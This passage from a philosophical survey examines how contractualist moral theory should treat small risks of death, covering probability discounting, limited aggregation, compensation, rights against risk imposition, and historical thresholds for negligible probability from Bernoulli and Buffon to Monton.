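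The view also has consequences for medicine. Two vaccines might each kill one person in four million, the first through random mutations and the second through a reaction in people with a rare gene. On Steuwer's view the second is harder to justify, because people with the gene are certain to die if they receive it. Steuwer accepts this. But officials often don't know which mechanism is at work, and it would be strange if finding out could make a vaccination programme wrong without changing how many people the vaccine saves or kills.

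Whatever we decide about chance, Steuwer's proposal deals only with Dust. In Wheel, a discounted complaint is still just as insensitive to numbers, and defenders of discounting still have to explain what to do about that.

### Accepting the verdict

One possibility is to accept that the government may spin the wheel. Steuwer does, and offers the victim a justification. Suppose you could save Bob's leg by calling an ambulance, with a tiny chance that it would skid and kill you. You would have to call it. Since you weren't entitled to let Bob lose his leg to protect yourself from so small a risk, you can't complain that the government, which has no special reason to favour you, didn't protect you that way.

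This also caps the risk at a lower level than comparing complaints does. Nobody has to accept a one-in-five chance of death to save a stranger's leg. The duty to accept risk for this purpose might end at, say, one in 100,000. But that limit would still permit 400 deaths in a state of 40 million people.

Steuwer tests the reply on a wheel that drops ten balls and kills ten people. Most of us want to save the ten and let Bob lose his leg. Most people would also allow a vaccine that prevents a disease from making every Californian limp for two months, even though it would kill about ten of them, or one in four million. But if we had to choose between sparing everyone the limp and saving Bob's leg, a contractualist would save the leg, because no single person's limp is as bad as losing a leg. Together, these judgments put preventing the limps before saving the ten lives, the ten lives before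 the leg, and the leg before preventing the limps. This ranking is circular, so at least one of the judgments must be given up.

Steuwer gives up the judgment that the ten lives come before Bob's leg. One could defend that judgment on the grounds that the vaccine is a good gamble for everyone who receives it, whereas Californians gain nothing from having the wheel instead of Bob's injury. Steuwer replies that the vaccine would seem permissible even if a few unidentified people were already immune and stood to gain nothing. But the circle doesn't show which judgment is mistaken, and someone who thinks numbers matter could just as well reject the last judgment in the circle and say that 40 million limps are worse than one lost leg.

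### A separate reason to save more lives

Frick rejects some of the conclusions that discounting leads to. He would rescue the trapped miner instead of making the mine safer for 100 others. With 1,000 others, though, the same safety measures would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that we should let the trapped miner die if the number of expected deaths is high enough, though the threshold may be above or below 20. Discounting can't explain this, because each person's discounted complaint is the same size however many others are at risk. Frick therefore adds a second principle that takes account of the much greater loss of life.

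Rüger calls this ad hoc. Scanlon already limits contractualism to one part of morality, what people owe to each other, and Frick now has to use considerations from outside contractualism even within that part. If defenders of discounting may appeal to the total loss of life whenever their theory gives a bad answer, their opponents may do so too. Nor does this appeal help with the hostages in opaque boxes, since adding up well-being also favours killing the person behind ordinary glass.

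Still, the move isn't unusual. Most people who believe in individual rights think it permissible to violate one to prevent a catastrophe, and Steuwer suggests that a large enough number of deaths could override a complaint like Bob's in the same way. But neither Frick nor Steuwer says how large the number must be, and whether a policy that endangers millions of people is permissible would depend almost entirely on that number.

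### Adding up some complaints

The remaining option is to let people combine their complaints. This would protect the Californians under the wheel, but without some limit it would also mean leaving Jones in the transmitter room for the sake of the football fans.

Steuwer raises two objections to the view that, because death is more serious, small risks of death can add up while small annoyances cannot. First, suppose that, for one person, missing fifteen minutes of the match is exactly as bad as a one-in-40-million chance of death. We should surely spare a million fans the interruption before sparing one person that risk, so annoyances can add up against risks of death. Second, suppose that we can save either of two strangers, but saving the first means calling an ambulance, which creates a tiny risk to passers-by. If even tiny risks of death had special weight, we would have to save the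 second stranger for that reason alone, which seems wrong.

Steuwer prefers limited aggregation, on which complaints add up only when they are close enough in strength to the complaint on the other side. This can matter when the risks are large. Suppose you can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and save one of two others, chosen by a coin toss. A 50% chance of death is close enough to certain death that the two in the south may combine their complaints. Steuwer thinks they win, because going north would also distribute the chances less fairly. But a one-in-40-million risk is a far weaker complaint than the loss of a leg, so limited aggregation doesn't help the Californians under the wheel.

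Limited aggregation also has problems. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, answers Joe Horton's argument that on some versions of the view, a losing group can start to win even though the other side has gained more claims, and stronger ones. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that a related challenge from Horton arises even without risk, so it isn't a special problem for people who discount.

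### Is one expected death as bad as another?

Much of the unease about discounting comes from the thought that an expected death should count the same however it comes about. Steuwer's version of this idea, Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, is that we should treat two cases alike if they differ only in how the same expected losses are spread over the possible outcomes. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that contractualists can't accept this principle, even if they judge by outcomes and refuse to discount, though it sounds like one that opponents of discounting should accept.

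In Zameska's example, you must choose between two acts. In Gun, you point a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at somebody and pull the trigger once. In Box, you destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is a sixth of a life either way, but Zameska thinks you must destroy the box, because contractualism is about justifying yourself to real people. If you pull the trigger and the box was empty, you have endangered a real person for the sake of nobody, whereas if you destroy the box and someone was inside, you have at least chosen between two real people with equally strong complaints. The distinction between chance and ignorance doesn't explain the difference, since the bullet and the contents of the box are both already in place when you decide.

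The argument is less decisive than it looks. If someone is in the box and the chamber is empty, destroying the box kills one person to spare another who was in no danger. If the two setups are independent, the chance of this is 1/6 × 5/6, or about 14%, the same as the chance that you shoot someone to spare an empty box. Zameska treats only the second mistake as a failure of justification, because the person facing the gun exists whether or not it is loaded. But a contractualist who judges by outcomes needs a reason to give that person a full complaint when the gun would have done them no harm.

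Zameska's position also brings back the problem of numbers. If the box has a one-in-six chance of containing a hundred people, destroying it kills nearly 17 people on average, a hundred times as many as firing the gun. Zameska's priority for people who certainly exist still seems to favour destroying the box. Zameska admits that this looks extremely implausible, attributes it to the ban on adding up complaints, and allows that some readers may take it as an argument against contractualism itself.

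## What if a complaint keeps its full weight however unlikely the harm?

Each of the hundred labourers in the mined field has a 1% chance of injury, and exactly one will be badly hurt. Defenders of the full-weight view think that labourer's complaint should count in full, because the labourer will suffer the whole harm, and not knowing beforehand who it will be doesn't make the harm smaller.

### The victim nobody can name

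Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, who devised the case, argues that once we know a principle will harm somebody, that person's complaint should reflect "the full magnitude of the harm", whether or not we can identify them. Suikkanen calls this the Argument from Irrelevant Information. Suppose a scout reports that the mine lies in the strip where a labourer called Tom will be digging. Everyone now agrees that somebody must remove it, even if that person catches pneumonia as a result. The scout has added only a name, and Tom is no more worth protecting than anyone else who might have been digging there. It is hard to see why the complaint should be 99% weaker without the name.

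Scanlon originally had a different reason for judging by outcomes. Suppose a rule selects a few people at random and forces them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. The rule might improve everybody's prospects, since the chance of selection is tiny and everyone would benefit from the discoveries. If complaints depend on prospects, nobody has a complaint against the rule, yet a person being forced through the experiments plainly does. Frick's Decomposition Test also forbids the experiments, so the example mainly supports the complaints of people whose fate is already settled.

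Frick also finds an inconsistency in the full-weight view. If Clara were the only child with the virus, received the risky vaccine and died, she would have no complaint, because the vaccine was the best choice for her. But if she were one of a million children, she would have a full complaint, because somebody was bound to die. Frick sees this as another form of aggregation, since what would have happened to other children strengthens Clara's complaint. Rüger replies that adding up headaches is objectionable because nobody feels the total, whereas when many small risks add up to a death, one person suffers all of it. This is a good answer to the charge of aggregation, but it doesn't explain why Clara's complaint should depend on how many other children were vaccinated.

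Fried raises a different difficulty. Before anyone is stranded, Jane would agree that a lifeguard should save five swimmers instead of one, because she is more likely to be among the five. If she turns out to be the one, she will want to withdraw her agreement. Contractualism requires that we listen to Jane as an individual, but it doesn't specify whether to go by her view before or after she is stranded.

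### When perhaps nobody will die

Reibetanz Moreau limited the argument to cases where somebody is certain to suffer the harm. Steuwer shows that, with this limit, a remote possibility that nobody involved cares about can reverse the verdict. Suppose a coin toss will benefit A and harm B if it lands heads, and do the reverse if it lands tails. Someone is certain to lose and so has a full complaint, which may rule out the toss even if it is a good gamble for both. But if the coin could also land on its edge, and nobody would lose in that case, the harm is no longer guaranteed, and A and B may go ahead.

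In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer uses a looser test, counting a harm as foreseeable when the probability that at least one person suffers it is near one. Endörfer equates this with each of *n* people facing a chance of about 1/*n*, but if those risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim is only about 63%. A test of this kind also still makes complaints jump in size at some arbitrary point.

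To remove the jump, Otsuka discounts a harm by the chance that somebody will suffer it, instead of the chance that any particular person will. Steuwer's suggestion about the worst-off person is one way to do this. We can extend it to everyone else by ranking people from worst-off to best-off in each possible outcome. We then assign each position in the ranking its own complaint and discount it by the chance that whoever fills that position is harmed.

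In the case with 40 million guns, the worst-off Californian has a 63% chance of being dead. If death counts for 10, that person has a complaint of 6.3, and the second worst-off has a complaint of 2.6. Both are stronger than Bob Johnson's complaint of 2 about losing his leg, so he must lose it.

The next table applies the method to a policy that gives each person a separate one-in-a-million chance of death:

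| People exposed | Expected deaths | Chance that somebody dies | Strongest complaint, proportional discounting | Strongest complaint, discounting by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | *H*/1,000,000 | about *H*/1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | *H*/1,000,000 | 0.63 *H* |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | *H*/1,000,000 | almost *H* |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% | *H*/1,000,000 | *H* |

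Discounting by position makes the number of people matter, but only up to a point. Between the last two rows, expected deaths rise a hundredfold, but the strongest complaint hardly changes. Someone who holds this view needs another principle, such as Scanlon's tie-breaker, to explain why a thousand deaths are worse than ten.

As with the shared coin toss, the method gives little protection when everyone would live or die together. Steuwer's example is a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing everybody in California. The expected number of deaths is one, as with the roulette wheel, but under this method the government should save Bob's leg. Multiplying the complaint by the number of people who share it would reverse this result, but only by bringing back aggregation.

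### Gridlock

Endörfer adapts an example about air travel that several philosophers have used. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, over a lifetime, of being hit by something falling off an aircraft. Suppose a hit is always fatal. About ten people will die, and the chance that nobody does is roughly 1 in 22,000. As with the bridge that kills one of its builders, no traveller would lose as much by not flying as a victim loses by dying, so if the victims' complaints keep their full weight, flying is not permissible.

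The same reasoning applies to roads and much else. Ashford (2003) argues in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* that contractualism would remain extremely demanding in any state of the world we could realistically bring about. Fried borrows John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for a situation in which almost every action has someone who can veto it. Fried points out that few of us would volunteer to die so that other people could avoid chicken pox or cross a river faster.

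The size of the problem depends on whether we assess a single flight or flying as a whole. If the ten deaths are spread over ten million flights, each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of killing anybody. The strongest complaint anyone on the ground has against a single flight is then *H*/1,000,000, and a passenger who would miss a wedding without it has a stronger one, so each flight is permissible even though flying as a whole is not. Fried makes a similar point about a flu vaccine that kills one recipient in a million. We can describe this as a tiny risk to each person or, if ten million people receive it, as ten deaths, and philosophers often change their verdict when they switch descriptions. Contractualists who assess principles instead of single acts have to use the second description, which leads to gridlock.

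### How much care is enough?

Scanlon's original solution was to require reasonable precautions. Although we must interrupt the football broadcast to rescue Jones, a company that takes such precautions may build new transmission towers to give viewers a better picture, even if some of the builders will probably suffer injuries as bad as his. Scanlon explained that leaving Jones in pain withholds help from someone who needs it, while the company only fails to prevent accidents. Fried suspects that the intended difference is really between certain and uncertain harm, and doubts that this can justify treating the two cases differently. No act is completely certain to hurt anyone, since even a gun held to someone's head can misfire.

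James Lenman's proposal, as Suikkanen describes it, also depends on what people could have known. The victim looks back after the accident but judges the other person's action by the information available at the time. Someone hit by a careful driver has suffered the full harm but has no objection to how the driver behaved.

But how much care is adequate? Suppose an extra inspection would add a dollar to every air fare and save one life. Losing a dollar doesn't compare with losing a life, so the airline has to carry out the inspection. The same argument applies to the next inspection, and the one after that. If we compare burdens one person at a time, the airline may stop only when further precautions would be useless or when fares are so high that some passenger's burden is comparable to death. Cai, whose work Endörfer discusses, proposes as a modest minimum that people may reject a risk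 if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. This covers cheap improvements but not the expensive ones people argue about.

Scanlon's point that stricter principles would be too confining shows that we can't ban all risky activities together. It doesn't settle which ones to allow, because giving up any single activity would burden each person far less. The obvious way to choose is to compare a precaution's total burden with the number of deaths it prevents, and Fried thinks many contractualist principles amount to aggregation under another name.

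### Paying the victim

Another way to permit flying is to compensate the people it injures. Cai's principle requires anyone who imposes a risk to guarantee its victims enough compensation to reasonably reduce their harm. Suppose debris hits Jeb, an Amish farmer, who survives but loses his left arm, and $500,000 would fully make up for the loss. If he receives that sum, his remaining burden is smaller than the one travellers would bear without aircraft. Even a contractualist who gives his injury full weight can then permit flying.

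To show why the ex ante view has trouble justifying this payment, Endörfer compares two schemes for the ten million people under the flight paths:

- Pay $500,000 to each person who is injured and nothing to anybody else.
- Pay everyone $0.50 in advance and nothing more to those who are injured.

Both cost about $5 million, and both are worth $0.50 to each person beforehand. If the advance payment rises to $1, a risk-neutral person should prefer it. It would then be permissible to tell Jeb, lying in his field without an arm, that he has already received his dollar. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

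Defenders of the ex ante view might say that we have a separate duty to help injured people. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only emergency treatment, Jeb is still far worse off than he could easily have been. If it requires as much help as full compensation would, it also removes Jeb's complaint on the ex post view. The ex post view can then permit flying too, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

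Most people are cautious, though, and would prefer the insurance to its exact value in cash. Endörfer replies that a slightly larger cash payment would win them over, but this is less convincing. Suppose farmers consider $1 in cash just as good as the insurance. The insurance costs half as much, so every passenger has a small complaint against paying cash, and no farmer has a complaint on the other side. Endörfer says that the saving to each passenger is too small to matter, but in a one-by-one comparison even a tiny complaint is decisive if it is unopposed. The ex ante view can therefore recommend compensating Jeb in this case, but its reason is to save passengers a few cents, which is still rather callous.

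On any view, compensation can't make every risk permissible. Nobody may fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, even if they pay for the injury afterwards. More importantly, nobody can compensate the dead. Money can help the family, but the complaint belongs to the person who died. According to Endörfer, preventing a comparable loss to others can still justify a fatal risk. If speeding ambulances kill one pedestrian but save two patients, one patient's claim balances the pedestrian's, and the second patient's claim justifies the speeding. Flying might be justified in the same way if grounding aircraft would put enough people on the roads to cause more deaths there.

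Endörfer accepts that an activity without such a justification should stop. Perhaps we shouldn't route aircraft over people's homes, or permit construction projects on which we can expect workers to die. This position is consistent, and it would require changing much of how we live.

### A right not to be put at risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that if you have a right that others not kill you, you also have a right that they not expose you to a chance of death, however small. This is less restrictive than the full-weight view because McCarthy thinks that infringing a right can be justified. For example, if you are on holiday and I need some of your medicine to save my life, I may take it, although doing so infringes your right and I will owe you compensation. The smaller the burden on you, the less it takes to justify infringing your right. McCarthy measures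 that burden by proportional discounting, so the right exists at any probability but gets weaker as the harm gets less likely.

McCarthy rejects the alternative view that people have a right only against high risks. Suppose a man can dump a chemical either in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If only the larger risk counts as high, using the river infringes nobody's rights, even though the expected number of deaths is 100,000 times greater than with the pond.

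Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, objects that McCarthy's theory makes rights too easy to override. Making toast creates a minute risk of a fire that kills the neighbours. If this infringes their rights, a wish for toast is enough to override a right. Smith compares making toast with a form of Russian roulette. Someone puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, and adding more revolvers could reduce it below the risk from the toaster. Pulling the trigger would still be outrageous. McCarthy explains such cases by the shooter's intention to endanger someone. But suppose that the shooter's toaster is broken and a third party has offered a slice of toast for pulling the trigger. The shooter then wants only the toast,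 and the act is hardly any better.

Smith's own account uses a second concept of risk, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be. If the gun fires, that needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber, but a fatal toaster fire would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith proposes that we have a right against actions that could kill us without anything abnormal happening.

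Like the full-weight view, this correctly implies that adding empty chambers to a gun does not make it acceptable to aim it at someone. It might also permit flying, since falling debris normally has a special explanation. But on Smith's account, a group faces a high risk of this kind only if some member of it does. So if each farmer's death would be abnormal, it would also be abnormal for any farmer at all to die, even when we are practically certain that about ten of them will. Smith suggests that we might also have a right against high probabilities of harm, but that wouldn't protect the farmers either, because each one's probability of being harmed is tiny.

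### Is a risk a harm if nothing happens?

A pure risk is one that never leads to the harm and that the person exposed to it never finds out about. If pure risks are harms, everyone under the flight path has a complaint, including the great majority who are never hit. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, defends this idea against Thomas Rowe. Both take a harm to be a setback to someone's legitimate interests.

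Rowe objects with two cases. In the first, Beth tries to shoot Adam with a gun that she reasonably believes has one bullet in its six chambers, but she has loaded a blank. The one-in-six risk exists only in Beth's mind, and her belief can't set back Adam's interests. In the second, Beth connects a gun to a lottery machine that will fire it at Adam if ball 13 comes up. Suppose a perfect predictor knows from the start that it won't. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, so the risk seems to do Adam no harm.

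Stefánsson replies that we should understand the probability as the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have, given all the relevant facts. Those facts exist outside anybody's mind, just as the facts that determine the temperature do. If perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner knows that ball 13 won't come up, so the probability is zero and Adam was never at risk. This answers Rowe, but it also means that there are no pure risks to count as harms wherever perfect prediction is possible, because a harm that doesn't happen had a probability of zero all along.

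Suikkanen needs only the weaker claim that people can object to living under a risk. Smith's sleeping man, for example, could object to the roulette even if the gun never fired. Suikkanen thinks a victim has two complaints, one about the harm and one about the risk, and that we may add them together because both belong to the same person. He hopes that adding them will let someone who judges by outcomes choose Vaccine 2, which kills about 1,000 of a million children, over Vaccine 1, which paralyses one leg of every child.

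If a paralysed leg is a harm of 2 and death a harm of 10, a child who dies under Vaccine 2 is 8 worse off than under Vaccine 1, and a child whom Vaccine 1 paralyses is 2 worse off than if healthy. Multiplying harms by probabilities gives risk complaints of 2 against Vaccine 1 and 0.01 against Vaccine 2. Adding these to the complaints about harm gives totals of 4 against Vaccine 1 and 8.01 against Vaccine 2, so Vaccine 1 is still preferable. To reverse the result, a risk of harm would have to count about three times as much as the harm itself. Suikkanen allows for versions of the view that give risk a great deal of weight, but it is hard to see why the prospect of losing the use of a leg should be so much worse than losing it.

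### The claim that survives

On a defensible full-weight view, the strongest complaint is *C* = *P* × *H*, where *P* is the probability that at least one person dies. The view no longer holds that *C* = *H* whatever the odds. Not knowing who the victim will be never reduces the strongest complaint. Other people can answer it by showing that more people would die under the alternative, or that they took all the care a reasonable principle demands. If the victim survives, they can also compensate for the loss. They can't answer it merely by saying that the victim's odds were excellent. For most everyday risks, though, the verdict depends on how much care a reasonable principle demands, and we can't learn that by comparing complaints one by one.

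## Could a chance of death be too small to count at all?

The cutoff view rests on the idea that a small enough chance counts for nothing, which is much older than contractualism. The idea began three centuries ago as an answer to a puzzle about gambling, and the best argument for it still involves gambles with enormous prizes.

### A game worth any price

In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent a colleague in Paris a problem that became famous as the St. Petersburg game. Another mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, later simplified it. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays you 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 if it happens on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Your expected winnings are:

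1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

This sum grows without limit, so a player who goes by expected value should pay any price to play once. Cramer thought nobody with good sense would pay even 20 coins.

Bernoulli proposed a solution in a letter of February 1714, which Richard Pulskamp translates in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Cases with a very small probability, he wrote, "must be neglected and counted for nulls". In 1728 he tried to work out how small. He reasoned that somebody who won't pay 20 coins to play must regard winning more than 20 as impossible. The prizes above 20 (32, 64, 128 and so on) have a combined probability of 1/32, so this person must be treating a chance of 1/32 as nothing. By 1732 Bernoulli had settled on keeping the prize of 16 coins, which has a chance of 1/32, and dropping everything less likely.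 The game is then worth two and a half coins. He admitted that he couldn't fix an exact cutoff, since there is no more reason to treat a chance of 1/100 as nothing than a chance of 1/99.

Cramer preferred to put a limit on value. If no fortune above about 17 million coins would please him more than 17 million, the game is worth 13 coins. Nicolaus Bernoulli replied that people refuse to pay 20 because they will almost certainly lose, not because they see a limit to the value of money. He said they give no thought to what they would do with a hundred million.

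### Buffon's man of fifty-six

The French naturalist Buffon argued in 1777 that everyone should treat any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. In an essay translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, he observed that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry that he will die today. According to Buffon's mortality tables, the odds against his dying within 24 hours were 10,189 to 1. Buffon reasoned that nothing frightens people more than death, so if a mature and experienced man is unmoved by a chance of death this small, no one should be moved by an equally small chance of anything else.

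The odds come to about 98 micromorts a day, or a yearly risk of about 3.6%, but they include men who were already dying. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, raised this objection in a letter of 1762, noting that sick men do fear death and that the men who feel no fear run a smaller risk than average. He suggested a threshold of 1 in 100,000. Buffon granted that a healthy man's risk was somewhat lower but saw no need to change the threshold so much.

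The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), had a better objection. He agreed that people ignore such chances, but thought they do so out of thoughtlessness. He asked whether you would be "perfectly easy" if a public lottery were going to pick somebody for immediate death and your name were on one of the 10,000 tickets. Buffon had tried to avoid objections about human feelings by saying that he was measuring the reasons for fear, not the fear itself. But his only evidence about the reasons is that men of 56 are not afraid. People can also be calm about a danger that nobody can remove and still object when someone adds to it.

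The mathematician Condorcet used a more suitable comparison, which *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) reports. He subtracted a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day from a 47-year-old's and got 1 in 144,768, a difference he thought nobody would worry about. This measures an added risk, which is what a policy imposes, but Gibbon's objection applies to it too.

### The mugger

The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the rule and named it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton says we should round very small probabilities down to zero before calculating, whatever is at stake. He relies on the St. Petersburg game and on *Pascal's mugging*, a story Nick Bostrom published in 2009. In Kosonen's version, a stranger asks for a little money and promises in return to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion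 happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If you think the chance that this is true is one in a quadrillion, the offer is worth a thousand happy days on average, and you should pay. If you think the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more.

In a moral case of the same kind, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, compares a charity that will certainly save one life with another that has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. The second saves ten lives on average, so expected value favours it, but choosing it means letting someone die for a project that is practically certain to save no one. Likewise, a threat to enough people will outweigh any present good, no matter how far-fetched the threat is, unless we treat its probability as zero or limit how bad an outcome can be.

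Luck doesn't even out over many choices when the chances are this small, which undermines a common defence of expected value. Buffon had a child play the St. Petersburg game 2,048 times, and the average prize was 4.91 écus, so a gambler paying 20 a game would have lost about 31,000. A gamble with a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of success is roughly as likely to pay off as a coin is to land heads 51 times in a row. Someone who took it once a second for 80 years would have about a 1 in 800,000 chance of ever winning. I find this the most persuasive argument for a cutoff, although there are other ways to resist the mugger. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep classical decision theory and argue that many other equally far-fetched possibilities offset the one the mugger describes.

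### Fourteen orders of magnitude

Monton suggests a threshold of one in 2 quadrillion, but allows that it is partly subjective and that reasonable people may choose others. Neugebauer (2010) collects several other thresholds in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*. The last column of the table below gives the expected number of deaths if 8 billion people each faced a chance of death exactly at the threshold.

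| Author | Threshold | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1 in 32 | 250 million |
| D'Alembert | 1 in 128 | 62.5 million |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | about 55,000 |
| Borel, "human scale" | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.000004 |

The first two were thinking about money, so it would be unfair to assume they meant their thresholds to apply to deaths. Borel, a French mathematician, was describing events that we may treat as impossible, and he set far lower limits for events on the scale of the Earth (1 in 10¹⁵) and the cosmos (1 in 10⁵⁰). Regulators have set their own official de minimis levels.

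Even among the thresholds chosen with death in mind, the result depends on which one we use. Under Buffon's, nobody would have a complaint against a policy that kills hundreds of thousands of people. Monton's avoids that result, but it doesn't solve the problem that led Nozick to consider a threshold. The farmers under the flight path face a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is 2 billion times Monton's threshold. A threshold that permits flying has to be near the top of the table.

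### Outcomes, states and tails

"Ignore small probabilities" is also less precise than it sounds, because we have to say what the probabilities are probabilities of. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000. A chemical plant has four valves, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing this year, and no two can fail together. If any of the first three fails, two people die. If the fourth fails, 100 people die. Ordinary expected deaths are 3/2,000 × 2 + 1/2,000 × 100 = 0.053. There are three main ways to apply the cutoff:

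- Ignore unlikely outcomes, which Kosonen calls naive discounting. Two deaths have a probability of 3 in 2,000, so they count. A hundred deaths have a probability of 1 in 2,000, so they don't. That leaves 0.003 expected deaths.
- Ignore unlikely states of the world, or state discounting. Each valve's failure is a separate state with a probability of 1 in 2,000. All four drop out, leaving zero.
- Trim the tails, or tail discounting. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, then cut off the worst thousandth of the probability and the best thousandth. The worst thousandth consists of the fourth valve's failure and a third of the probability of two deaths. That leaves 0.002.

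(Each rule then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, which hardly changes these figures.)

The results of the first two rules depend on how we describe the case. If each valve threatens a different pair of people, and we count the deaths of Ann and Bob as a different outcome from the deaths of Carl and Dina, naive discounting also gives zero. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) illustrates the problem with a simple game. A machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large number, and you receive that many dollars. If the top number is 999, you win $499 on average and can't lose more than $1. But each result has a probability of 1 in 1,001, so under naive discounting you would ignore all of them.

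Tail discounting handles this game easily, since trimming both ends leaves the average unchanged. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) set out this version in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, though they don't endorse it. When a person's only possible outcomes are living and dying, their complaint is zero up to the threshold *t* and roughly (*p* − *t*) × *H* above it. The complaint therefore rises gradually from zero, whereas under the simplest cutoff view it jumps to *t* × *H* at the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas also use the trimmed outcomes to break ties, so if two plants differ only in whether they have the fourth valve, we should still choose the one without it.

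### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory that avoids cases like the mugging has some other drawback. In their example, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance that the ticket works by only a tenth of a percent.

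| Trades | Years of life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 9,205 | 10^9,205 | just over 1 in 10,000 |
| 35,214 | 10^35,214 | just over 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

There are three things a theory can do with this sequence:

- It can be timid, and hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
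- It can be reckless, and prefer a minute chance of a large enough prize to any sure thing, however good.
- It can be non-transitive, and hold that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

Any theory must be timid, be reckless, or deny that "better than" is transitive. If a theory isn't timid, then at every stage some larger prize makes the next ticket better, even though its chance of winning is slightly lower. A long enough series of these steps brings the probability as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. The argument doesn't depend on expected value theory, so a different attitude to risk won't avoid the conclusion. A cautious person in Buchak's sense gives small chances of a prize less weight, but as long as the weight is above zero, a big enough prize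 will make up for it.

If value has no upper limit, maximizing expected value is reckless. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however slight, to any finite good. Someone who values the St. Petersburg game at its expected value would also trade any winnings, however large, for another play. The cutoff view avoids these consequences by being timid, which means that at the threshold, a tiny difference in probability matters more than any difference in the prize. Under tail discounting, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

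A cutoff would do little to help the person on the deathbed. They would stop after 9,205 trades with Buffon's threshold and after 35,214 with Monton's, and either way they would be almost certain to die that night. To keep even a 50% chance of survival, they would have to ignore every chance below one half, which would be absurd anywhere else. A limit on value, like Cramer's, works better. If ten billion happy years are nearly as good as any longer life could be, it makes sense to stop at about the tenth trade. But limits are much less plausible when the prize is other people's lives, because saving a person is worth just as much when many others are already safe.

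The argument also has little bearing on ordinary complaints about risk. Under proportional discounting, a person's complaint against a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of death is a quadrillionth of *H*, which is too small to dominate other complaints. Even if complaints are added together, 2 quadrillion people, 250,000 times the world's population, would have to face a risk at Monton's threshold before it outweighed one certain death. Tiny chances dominate only when a theory adds up astronomical numbers of people, or when a single life can be astronomically long.

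### No complaint, a weak one, or one not worth the trouble

People who call a risk negligible may mean any of three things. One is the strict cutoff view, that the person exposed has no complaint at all, so nobody needs a reason for imposing the risk. Under Buffon's threshold, Smith's sleeping man would have no complaint against somebody who exposed him to a 1 in 600,000 chance of death for a slice of toast, which is hard to accept.

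A more modest claim is that the complaint exists but is too weak to affect the decision. This needs no cutoff, since proportional discounting already implies it whenever anyone has a moderately strong interest on the other side. The two claims differ when nobody has such an interest. If a factory could remove a one-in-a-billion risk to its neighbour by turning a dial, without burdening anyone, then even the tiniest complaint means it must turn the dial. The refined cutoff, which uses ignored outcomes to break ties, gives the same answer, so in practice it is closer to this second claim than to the first.

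The third claim concerns whether a risk is worth the effort of thinking about it. For someone with 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-billion chance of death shortens life by about 1.3 seconds on average, so it isn't worth ten seconds of worry. But if all 8 billion people faced the same risk and had as long to live, the total loss would be more than 300 years, and an official should spend an afternoon on it. The point at which a risk stops being worth anyone's attention therefore depends on how many people share it and how hard it is to investigate, not on its probability alone. A fixed threshold can still be useful as a convention. Nicolaus's uncle Jakob Bernoulli, whom Neugebauer quotes, wanted magistrates to decide whether 99% or 99.9% should count as certainty in court, so that judges couldn't favour one side.

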